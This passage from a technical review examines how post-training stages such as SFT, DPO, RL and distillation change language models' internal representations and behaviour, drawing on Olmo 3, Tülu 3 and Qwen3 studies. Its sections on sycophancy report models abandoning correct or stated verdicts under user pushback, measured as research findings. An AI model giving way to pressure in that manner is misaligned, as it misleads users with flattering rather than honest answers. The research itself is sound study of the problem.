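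A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them, classing about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content and only 8.6% as related to reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. The proportions are weak evidence for this, because the sample texts were chains of thought about mathematics, science and code, where many features will activate on technical words. A new feature in the added network also does not imply a new representation, since it may respond to something the base model already encoded.

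For their causal tests of hesitation, Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that activate at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. Together these are 2.4% of the total.

| Features in the added network | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except the hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
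| Only the formatting features | 0.2 |
| Only the hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
| Only both groups | 8.2 |

The two groups of features together were sufficient for writing "wait", and adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. These results are more informative than the finding that the features were necessary, which was expected because they were chosen for promoting "wait". Removing both groups also cut the length of answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025.

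Hu and colleagues traced what led the model to write one "Wait" just after it had reached the correct answer, 70. Hesitation features, formatting features and the base model's own representations contributed. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no feature that detected an error. Much of the visible self-doubt may therefore be a habit tied to the chat format, which would explain why the model could lose it with so little harm.

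In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that fired more on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few words typical of reasoning into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of these features. A feature that distinguishes a distilled model from its base, even one with a name like "self-reflection", may therefore respond to the vocabulary of reasoning without contributing to the reasoning itself.

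### RL with thinking switched off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought. In Qwen3, an empty thinking block in the prompt switches thinking off, as if the model had already finished thinking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with thinking switched off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. The original model scored 74% with thinking switched on.

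They suspected that RL had mostly brought back the thinking mode, and they measured this in the text and in the activations. For the text, they used the original model to calculate how much more probable each token of an answer was with thinking on than with it off, and averaged this over the answer to get a score. The think win rate is the chance that an answer scores higher than one of the original model's non-thinking answers. It rose from 50% to 94% for the 8B model, 86% for the 4B model and 84% for the 1.7B model.

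For the activations, let $v$ be the average difference between thinking on and thinking off in the original model at the middle layer, and $\delta$ the average change caused by RL with thinking off. The shift towards thinking is

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

This is 0 if RL caused no movement along $v$ and 1 if it covered the full distance between the modes. It was 0.56, 0.40 and 0.21 for the three models, from largest to smallest. In the 8B model, RL also moved the activations about as far in directions unrelated to $v$ (0.58 times the length of $v$).

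Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the accuracy gain depended on this shift. Using only the original model, they found the eight directions per layer that best separate the two modes. While the RL model wrote its answers, they kept resetting its activations along these directions to the values the original model would have had on the same tokens. This removed 75% of the gain. Resetting the eight directions of greatest variation removed 22%, and resetting random directions made almost no difference. The evidence from the reverse test is weaker. Giving the original model the RL model's values produced 50% of the gain, compared with 25% for the directions of greatest variation, but the difference is only 10 correct answers out of 180.

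They also multiplied the weight change from RL by factors greater than 1, without further training. With the change tripled, accuracy reached 72%, and half of the answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although none of them had opened one. No factor raised accuracy above that of the original model's thinking mode.

The change passes through attention heads that attend to the empty thinking block. In the 8B model, copying one head's output from the RL model into the original model reproduced 44% of the shift at a later layer. Yet deleting the part of the weight change that writes directly into the eight directions did not affect accuracy. Almost all of the shift came from the original weights acting on slightly different inputs.

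Rewarding correct answers brings back thinking, apparently because correct answers were already slightly more like thinking than incorrect answers to the same problem, by 3 percentile points on average. A single GRPO step on these answers moved the activations towards thinking, whereas a step with the advantages shuffled within each group moved them slightly away.

In this study, training reused abilities from earlier post-training, where the Qwen3 models had already learned to think. The study therefore doesn't show that a base model has the same abilities.

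### Thinking mode or longer answers

Thinking makes answers longer, and the extra length can itself help a model solve the problem. Two of the measures control for length. The judge's score is averaged per token, so length alone doesn't raise it, and Zhu and colleagues compare the two models' activations on identical text. The interventions also changed how much the 8B model wrote, so the accuracy results don't control for length.

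| Qwen3-8B with thinking off | Mean length in tokens | Reflective words per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,700 | 1.6 | 18.9% |
| After RL | 7,000 | 13.0 | 41.1% |
| After RL, eight directions reset | 4,200 | 3.9 | 24.4% |
| Original, with the RL model's values | 4,500 | 5.3 | 30.0% |
| Original, steered halfway towards thinking | 6,200 | 12.4 | 28.9% |

In the first four rows, accuracy rises with length, so the eight directions might control only how long the model keeps working. The last row suggests that length doesn't fully explain accuracy. Steering made the original model write nearly as much as the RL model, with about as many reflective words, but the steered model solved far fewer problems. RL may have taught the model something more, or steering may have damaged its reasoning. This row also comes from one attempt per problem. To separate the effects of length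 and mode, one could stop both models after the same number of tokens, or make the original model keep working for as long as the RL model does.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, come closer to such a separation for distillation. They made teachers by mixing the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model in different proportions, then trained small students on each teacher's answers with LoRA. As the ordinary model's share grows, the teacher's answers get shorter and eventually contain no thinking. Students of the teachers whose answers still contained thinking shared 5 to 8 of their 16 update directions. Removing these shared directions reduced the students' use of reflective words to between 0.2% and 10% of its earlier level.

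In one of the three pairs of models that Kim and colleagues mixed, the teacher's solutions halved in length while it was still thinking, then shortened by a similar amount when it stopped. The students kept 55% of the shared directions over the first step but only 17% over the second. Length alone can't easily explain that difference, but it comes from a single pair, and the researchers chose the reference for this comparison after seeing other results. For most combinations of teacher and student, removing the shared directions was often only slightly more effective than removing random directions that carried as much of the update. When the researchers added the shared directions at double strength to a student that gave short answers, it began to write reflective words but rarely finished a solution.

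### RL and distillation compared

Taken at face value, these results suggest that RL relies on the later layers a model already has, while distillation changes how they respond. A preliminary run in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is consistent with this. On a set of safety prompts, models trained from a base by RL alone had activations almost identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. The paper draws no general conclusion about RL from these few released models, and safety prompts are unlikely to reveal a change in mathematical reasoning. Distillation also preserves part of the base model. In *Thinking Sparks!*, about two-thirds of the attention heads active in the base model's circuits stayed active after distillation, along with all of the MLP blocks.

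None of these studies is a controlled comparison of the training methods. The work on backtracking, the two dictionary studies and the experiment with mixed teachers cover only distilled models, and the thinking-leakage experiments cover only RL on models that could already think. Venhoff and colleagues include both distillation and RL, but only their 32B models share a base, and those differ in training data as well as in method. Shi and colleagues use crosscoders to compare SFT and RL on the same problems, but SFT trains on a teacher's text and RL on the model's own. The Think track of Olmo 3 applies SFT, DPO and RL in sequence, so it can't show what each would have done if applied alone to the base model.

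In a fairly simple experiment that is still missing, researchers could train a base model with RL, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the RL model's chains of thought. The two trained models would write similar text, and researchers could measure how far steering the base model closes the gap to each. If steering closed most of the gap in both cases, the difference that Venhoff and colleagues found would come from the teacher's unfamiliar text rather than from imitation itself.

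## Released model families followed stage by stage

Most of the controlled experiments so far used short training runs. Developers of full-scale assistants rarely publish the checkpoints between the base model and the finished one. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), however, released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training for its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families, along with the data, so researchers can see at which stage a property appeared.

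Tülu 3 is a single line. It starts from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 and goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Olmo 3 has three tracks, for which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give these approximate data sizes at 7 billion parameters:

| Track | Starts from | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | base model | 2.3 million chains of thought | 200,000 pairs | 105,000 prompts |
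| Instruct | Think's SFT checkpoint | 2.2 million examples | 260,000 pairs | same method as Think |
| RL-Zero | base model | none | none | 105,000 prompts for each model |

Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the chains of thought in Think's training examples. The Instruct examples come from a wider range of models, include tool calls and leave out the reasoning. RL-Zero is a set of models, each trained with RL on a different kind of task, such as mathematics, code or instruction following.

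Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the three tracks are not independent branches. By the time Instruct reaches DPO, it has trained on about 4.5 million examples, half of them chains of thought. Anything that Think and Instruct share may therefore come from Think's SFT rather than from the base model. Llama 3.1 allows a cleaner comparison, because Ai2 (Tülu 3), Meta (Llama 3.1 Instruct) and Nous Research (Hermes 3) each trained an assistant from it separately.

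### What changes from one checkpoint to the next

Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages can show when a change occurred. A property that is missing after SFT but present after DPO arose during DPO. Any difference between two models trained from the same base arose after their training diverged.

The cause of a change between stages is much harder to identify than the change itself, because the method, data, starting point and amount of training all change at once. Any stage-by-stage test has this problem, whether it measures sycophancy or a model's judgments about truth and authorship. Developers also usually release only one run of each stage, so readers can't compare the change with the variation between repeated runs.

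### Effective rank in Tülu 3.1

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions of activation space a model uses. They recorded the last layer's activation at the end of many texts and calculated the variance along each principal direction. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

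$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose the activations have four dimensions. If each direction carries 25% of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one carries 70% and the others 10% each, it is about 2.6. If one carries 97% and the others 1% each, it is 1.2.

In Tülu 3.1, an updated 8-billion-parameter version, the effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and then fell steadily during RLVR. Li and colleagues repeated Ai2's SFT and DPO runs to get checkpoints from within those stages. They had a theoretical reason to expect the rise during DPO. The DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train image models to tell matching examples from non-matching ones, and those losses are known to raise the effective rank.

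It is hard to tell from this result whether training rebuilt the representations or perturbed them, because the effective rank counts directions without identifying them. It would stay the same if training replaced every feature with an unrelated one of the same variance. It can also rise without any new direction. If the variances in the second example above are 7, 1, 1 and 1, halving the largest raises the effective rank from 2.6 to 3.3.

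Such a change might have little effect on the model's performance. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from the pretrained OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

One also cannot infer the training method from the direction of the change. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, and during pretraining Li and colleagues saw the effective rank collapse, then grow two- or threefold, then shrink again. The same loss can apparently expand or compress the geometry, depending on the data and how far training has gone.

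They suspect that the geometry expands during SFT because the model memorises the training examples. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The checkpoints with more pretraining did better on held-out examples of the same kind but worse on a different dataset. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because the experiment varied the length of pretraining and not how much the geometry expanded during SFT.

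### Pass@16 and pass@256

Li and colleagues link the compression during RLVR to a narrower search for solutions. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the final model, after 2,400 RLVR steps, beat the DPO model at pass@16, but both the DPO model and an earlier RLVR checkpoint beat it at pass@256.

The lead can switch from one model to the other if, for example, the DPO model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and a second problem in 1%, and RLVR changes these rates to 50% and 0.1%.

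| | Pass@16, average | Pass@256, average |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 35% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 61% |

With 16 attempts, the RLVR model's gain on the first problem outweighs its loss on the second. With 256 attempts, the DPO model solves both problems nearly every time, while the RLVR model usually fails the second.

Effective rank fell and search narrowed together in one line of models, which doesn't show that the lower rank caused the narrower search. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. To show causation, they would need to change the effective rank without changing the training, or find the same relation across many RL runs.

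### Where the Olmo 3 tracks lose variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the answers of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints were on 15 tasks, but did not examine the models' activations. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, deleted any chain of thought, and used a separate text-embedding model to turn each answer into a vector. Their measure of diversity is the average cosine distance between the vectors for the same prompt, so it falls when a model keeps giving answers with the same meaning.

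| Track | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity. Nearly all of Think's loss came at SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since text from two teachers is less varied than text from many.

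Instruct's SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, although the Instruct row shows −38. That figure compares Instruct's SFT checkpoint with the base model, but the training started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the diversity left. Since SFT lowered diversity in the Think track and raised it in the Instruct track, neither result describes SFT in general. The broader data may explain the recovery, but a model that has lost most of its diversity may also regain some under almost any new data.

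RL also had mixed effects, slightly increasing diversity in Think and reducing it in Instruct. On GSM8K, Instruct's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity for correct answers only, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a coding test, so most of it came from eliminating wrong programs. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained, and on mathematics, 57% to 64% did.

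The RL-Zero models gained little on some of these tasks, which weakens RL-Zero's 93% as evidence that RL alone preserves a model's variety. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of questions correctly, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and Think 93%. A model that has changed less has had less opportunity to lose variety. A fairer comparison would train RL-Zero until it matched Think's accuracy.

### Think with its thinking switched off

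Think writes a chain of thought before it answers, and this could itself lead every answer to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty thinking block, so that the three Think checkpoints had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, but the answers were about as uniform as before. The clearest exception was story writing, where diversity rose slightly.

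They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the weights, not the format. The test rules out the written reasoning as the cause, but it doesn't show whether training changed a representation or its readout, since both are stored in the weights.

These results also weaken the link between effective rank and search. SFT and DPO raised the effective rank in Tülu 3.1, yet by the end of DPO both Think and Instruct gave much more uniform answers than their base model. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues compare activations across different texts, while Karouzos and colleagues compare answers to one prompt. A model can spread its activations for different prompts further apart and still answer each prompt in only one way. Pass@256 depends on the variety of answers to a single prompt, which effective rank doesn't measure.

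### Which questions a model gives way on

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides the strongest support for rebuilding in any released family. It follows 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training and examines separately how much a model gives way to the user and on which questions it does so.

Each trial begins with a short moral account, such as that of a person who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The effect of the opinion on account $i$ is

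$$M_i = \mathrm{mean}\big[\mathrm{logit}\,p_i(\text{opinion}) - \mathrm{logit}\,p_i(\text{neutral})\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model abandons the first verdict and $\mathrm{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The mean covers both first verdicts, both orders of the answer options and two wordings of the opinion. The neutral remark is needed because models also change their answers without any pressure.

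On the cookie account, the user's opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%, and Llama 3.1 Instruct's from 49% to 60%. These are increases of about 4.7 and 0.4 in log-odds. Huang and Cai picked this account because the two models differ so much on it. A model's item map consists of its $M_i$ values for all 240 accounts.

On average, yielding to the user's opinion develops mostly before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the user's opinion raised the chance that the model changed its answer by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining phase. Only 2,000 steps later, when instruction data entered the mix, the effect was 59 points. Post-training then changed the effect by about 15 points or less, lowering it in Instruct and raising it in Think.

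The item maps behave differently. To find how much of the final map an earlier checkpoint explains, Huang and Cai first predict the final map from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, which they call its profile. They then add the earlier checkpoint's own map and see how far the squared error (SSE) falls on accounts left out of the fit:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{SSE}(\text{profile and map})}{\mathrm{SSE}(\text{profile})}$$

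If the profile alone leaves an error of 100 and adding the map reduces it to 8, then $I = 0.92$. The profile is included so that two maps don't count as agreeing only because the same accounts are unstable in both models. Because $I$ is a share of error, it looks more extreme than a correlation would. An $I$ of 0.11 corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.33, and 0.92 to one of 0.96.

| Final model | Base | Own SFT | Own DPO | Model from another track |
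|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 (Think) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 (Instruct) |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 (Think) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 (Instruct) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 (Llama 3.1 Instruct) |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 (Hermes 3) |

Knowing where the base model fails barely helps us predict where the finished model will fail, beyond what we can already predict from its profile. Most of the finished model's pattern of failures forms during SFT and DPO, and RL changes it little.

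Olmo 3 Instruct's training started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which already had nearly the final Think pattern (0.92). Yet no Think checkpoint predicted more than 0.23 of the final Instruct map, so Instruct must have lost most of the pattern it started with and acquired another.

Models trained with RL alone kept more of the base model's map. When the prompts marked speakers with plain labels, the base model predicted 0.94 of the map of the RL-Zero model for mathematics, 0.91 for code and 0.33 for instruction following. These values, which combine several kinds of pressure, fell to 0.76, 0.58 and 0.05 in the chat format that the finished models use. How much of the map remains therefore depends heavily on what the model is rewarded for and on the format of the test.

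### How reliable the item maps are

The maps are fairly repeatable within a model. When Huang and Cai combined all the forms of pressure, maps made with the answer options in opposite orders agreed at 0.93 to 0.99. For the stated-opinion map of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, agreement was 0.71 across answer orders and 0.70 across wordings. Measurement noise can't explain why Think predicts so little of this map, because the DPO checkpoint predicts it at 0.92.

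However, Huang and Cai report variation across accounts, not across training runs. Two Instruct models trained with different seeds might have quite different maps. If so, the gap between Think and Instruct would partly reflect chance rather than their training recipes.

In the Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 families, neighbouring pretraining checkpoints typically predicted only 0.01 to 0.13 of each other's maps. By this measure, a model's pattern of yielding was already changing greatly before post-training began, so the base model's failure to predict the final map is less surprising than it would be if the map had been stable.

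The table also leaves out what the profile explains, because $I$ excludes it by design. Along three of the routes, the profile of a pretraining checkpoint alone sometimes accounted for 30% to 45% of the final map. Some of what determines where a finished model yields was therefore already in place during pretraining.

A practical test that keeps this part shows a smaller difference. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of accounts on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most in its written replies. The DPO checkpoint identified 90% of these accounts, and another assistant trained from the same base model identified 50%. Random selection would identify about 20%.

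### From yielding to representations

Even a completely new item map would not prove that the model represents the accounts in a new way. Suppose a model represents how serious the harm in each account is and how ambiguous the situation is. If it gives way mostly on ambiguous accounts before training and mostly on harmless ones afterwards, its item map could change completely while its representations of both properties stayed the same. Huang and Cai also cite Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who found that directions for traits such as sycophancy, taken from early in pretraining, could still steer the finished models.

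Huang and Cai also recorded activations about three-quarters of the way through the layers and tested whether they improved the prediction of the final map. The base model's activations added 0.07 for the two Olmo 3 7B models and 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B models. The other track's activations added as much as 0.26 at 32B. Activations from unrelated models added as much as about 0.1, so it is doubtful that the base model's contribution is specific to its family. The contribution of the other 32B track is more clearly specific. Two tracks can therefore share information about where each will yield even when they yield on different accounts.

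They also built hybrid models that combined the early layers of one model with the later layers of a finished one. When the switch came after layer 8 of 32, the finished model's layers recreated some of its own pattern, beyond what the other model's behaviour predicted. This effect was 0.14 for Think when the early layers came from the base model and 0.67 when they came from Think's own SFT checkpoint. Most of the effect disappeared when they moved the switch to layer 16.

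This is evidence against the simplest form of a readout change, in which the second half of the network uses unchanged activations differently. In that case, the second half of the finished model should have recreated the pattern by itself. Layers 9 to 16 seem to matter, though the result may also reflect a poor fit between layers from different models. No single direction accounted for the pattern. Removing one probe direction left the map almost the same, and adding a direction changed how much the model yielded without reproducing the pattern in Think.

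### Factual questions

The two Olmo 3 7B tracks agree much more on factual claims than on moral accounts. Think predicts 0.43 of Instruct's stated-opinion map on factual claims and 0.11 on moral accounts, while Instruct predicts 0.44 and 0.14 of Think's, respectively. Huang and Cai give no reason for the difference.

The common SFT stage more likely explains why the two tracks yield on similar facts than knowledge of those facts inherited from the base model. If inherited knowledge were the reason, the base model should also predict the factual maps well, but it reaches only 0.07 and 0.15. Tülu 3 8B shares no post-training with the other Llama 3.1 assistants, and the best of them predicts only 0.01 of its factual map, less than on moral accounts. It may also matter that the profile explains less of the effect on factual claims (a median of 45%, compared with 71%), which leaves more of any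 shared pattern for the map to predict.

The difference is too unstable to support a strong conclusion. It shrinks in the chat format, where the factual values are 0.30 and 0.16. Think's factual map at 7B also fails the reliability check across answer orders, although the part of the map beyond the profile passes. Comparing how well Think's SFT checkpoint and the final Think model each predict Instruct's factual map would show whether the shared stage is responsible.

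### The data that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic

To find out what caused a change, researchers have to retrain a stage with one thing altered. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3's DPO stage in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, then pushed back in 11 ways, such as telling the model to acknowledge its mistake. Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after RL.

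The finding that Instruct yields less than its base model concerns moral accounts, so it need not conflict with this result. On factual claims, Huang and Cai also found an increase, from 39 percentage points in the base model to 50 in the final one.

The preference data has two main parts of 125,000 pairs each, plus 10,000 longer conversations. In the first part, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, as in Think's preference data. In the second, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each main part separately. The Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, higher than the full dataset did, while the judged pairs produced less than half of the increase from the full dataset.

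Hardly any of this data shows a model giving in. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those, the user is usually right and both answers accept the correction.

Sycophancy after DPO seems to depend on which models wrote the training answers. Qwen3-32B gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Because DPO trains on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, it can pass on traits of the model that wrote them even when no single answer shows those traits. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were preferred, sycophancy fell to 0.6%. They also trained models on answers from 15 different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

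They also changed the loss. SFT on the same preferred answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other losses that contrast preferred with rejected answers, including ORPO and SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO. The contrast between the answers therefore drives the effect. Similarly, Sun and colleagues could predict changes in Olmo's values from the average difference between preferred and rejected answers.

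In Tülu 3 8B, where all the preference pairs were judged, sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues trained Tülu's SFT checkpoint with DPO on Olmo 3's pairs, its sycophancy more than doubled. The same happened when they kept Tülu's prompts and had the two Qwen models write the answers. The released checkpoints alone would suggest that DPO makes Olmo more sycophantic and Tülu less so, but they wouldn't show that the difference came from the models that wrote the data.

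## Whether the model represents something new or reads it out differently

Huang and Cai's hybrids are one example of how researchers move parts between related models to separate a changed representation from a changed readout. They use three main methods:

- Probe transfer fits a probe on one model and runs it on another. For example, a probe learns to tell AI-written from human texts in the base model and then sorts new texts by the SFT model's activations.
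- Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another, such as layers 1 to 8 of the base model and layers 9 to 32 of the SFT model.
- Activation patching replaces the activations of chosen tokens at one layer. For example, the SFT model reads a text and a question, but at layer 16 it receives the base model's activations for the question.

These swaps make sense only between models with the same starting weights, because unrelated models use different directions for the same property. Stitching at a layer is the same as patching the activations of every token at that layer, so agreement between the two methods isn't independent evidence.

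### Judging who wrote a text

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied all three methods to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Everything a model needs for this judgment is in the prompt, so it doesn't have to recall any facts.

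Each text gets a score, the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of the answer "human". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, converts it into a measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion of the area lies. An AUC of 0.5, which is chance, gives a $d'$ of 0. An AUC of 0.76 gives a $d'$ of about 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives about −1.

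A general bias towards one answer can't make $d'$ negative. Suppose a model scores an AI text −3 and a human text −1, where positive scores mean AI, so it classifies both as human. Adding 2 to every score would remove some of this bias, but the model would then misclassify both texts. No threshold can classify both correctly, because the human text scores higher than the AI text.

Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, so separating the texts didn't require a deep understanding of authorship. The models' own answers were often near chance or ranked the texts in the wrong order. After post-training, for example, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. In 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to over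 95% of the texts, so $d'$ mostly reflects small differences in probability rather than how many answers were right.

Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that started at chance, this would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. Putting sixteen labelled examples in the prompt often improved the answers, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

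Post-training also changed how much the models relied on the prompt's stated share of AI texts. If that share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by $\ln 16$, or 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by 6% to 51% of that amount. In five of the six post-trained models, the log-odds rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, partly because these models gave more extreme scores in general.

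### The stage that changed the answers

For OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries, $d'$ fell from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after SFT, then barely changed, at −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RL. For Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, $d'$ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and also changed little afterwards. On the chats, however, Olmo 3 Instruct's $d'$ fell only at DPO.

Laubrock lists the RL-Zero track of Olmo 3 among the models but reports no result for it. That result would have been the most useful comparison, because the small changes after DPO and RL in OLMo 2 don't show what RL alone would do to a base model.

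The result for OLMo 2 also depends on the wording of the prompt. With a paraphrased question, post-training *raised* its $d'$ on the textbook summaries by 0.18. Across three wordings, the average decline was similar (0.29), but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with every wording, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single combination.

Other researchers can't rerun the authorship experiments because the newspaper texts are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students who wrote the chat messages haven't been asked to consent to publication. Partly for this reason, Laubrock repeated the main analyses with public data on the truth of statements.

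### Where the change lay

Post-training changed more than the final step from representation to answer. If it had changed only that step, the upper layers would determine how a stitched model answers, but the early layers did. With the first 8 of 32 layers from the Apertus base model and the rest from its SFT version, $d'$ was 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. With the first 8 layers from the SFT model and the rest from the base, $d'$ was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline.

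The hybrids sometimes scored outside the range of the two models they came from. With a single SFT layer below 31 base layers, Apertus scored 0.73, higher than either original model. When scores are this close to chance, a small disturbance can reorder many texts, so it is uncertain exactly which layers matter. Hybrids behaved normally on a set of factual statements, but those statements are a poor control because the models judged them well above chance.

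Patching at layer 16 traced the change to the part of the prompt after the text, which contains the question and the cue for the answer. Replacing the SFT model's activations there with the base model's raised Apertus from −0.04 to 0.41 and OLMo 2 from −0.50 to 0.04, roughly the base level in each case. Replacing the activations for the text itself had almost no effect.

This is compatible with a change in the early layers, because a layer applies the same weights to every token, including those of the question. But by layer 16, the question tokens have already taken in information from the text, so replacing the text's activations there can't undo what the lower layers passed on. When Laubrock patched at lower layers, the text's activations accounted for 22% to 64% of the difference in Apertus for most layers up to layer 12, but none of it in OLMo 2.

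The probe results agree with this. A probe trained on either the base or the post-trained model lost at most 0.15 of $d'$ on average when run on the other model at the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. However, many of the probes on text tokens had the maximum possible score, so a modest change would not show. Only the chats were a demanding test, and the largest loss on them was 0.16.

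In four of the six families, even new probes trained on the post-trained model decoded authorship less well at the last token. Post-training had therefore made some of the information harder to decode there, rather than only changing how later layers use it.

### Negated statements

The public data contain 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Each pair has one true statement and one false one. Probes reached the highest possible $d'$, 4.54, in every base model.

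| Model | Base answers | After SFT | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the answers of four models. The other two had nothing to fix, and one of them, Olmo 3, got slightly worse. The Gemma figures are less certain because their base models put only 18% and 25% of the probability on the words "True" and "False".

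Laubrock also trained a probe on plain statements like "The city of Bokaro is in India" and tested it on negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones (−1.28 and −1.43). It apparently measured whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". When trained the same way on the SFT models, it ranked the true statements higher (0.69 and 3.05).

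This looks like more than a new readout, and patching in OLMo 2 confirms it. Laubrock replaced the base model's layer 12 activations for the statement alone with those of the SFT model. This transferred 82% of the repair, so the base model's later layers could already use the SFT model's better encoding. The result was similar (75%) when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how the model encodes a negated statement even before the task appears in its context.

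The other models differed. In Apertus, the same kind of patch transferred at most 23%, and the repair appeared mainly at the tokens after the statement. In Gemma 3 12B, it transferred up to 45%, and at one layer the instruction before the statement carried 90%. In all four models, the tokens after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network upwards. Results from those layers alone would have suggested that the whole repair was in the readout.

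### Two thousand examples that set the direction

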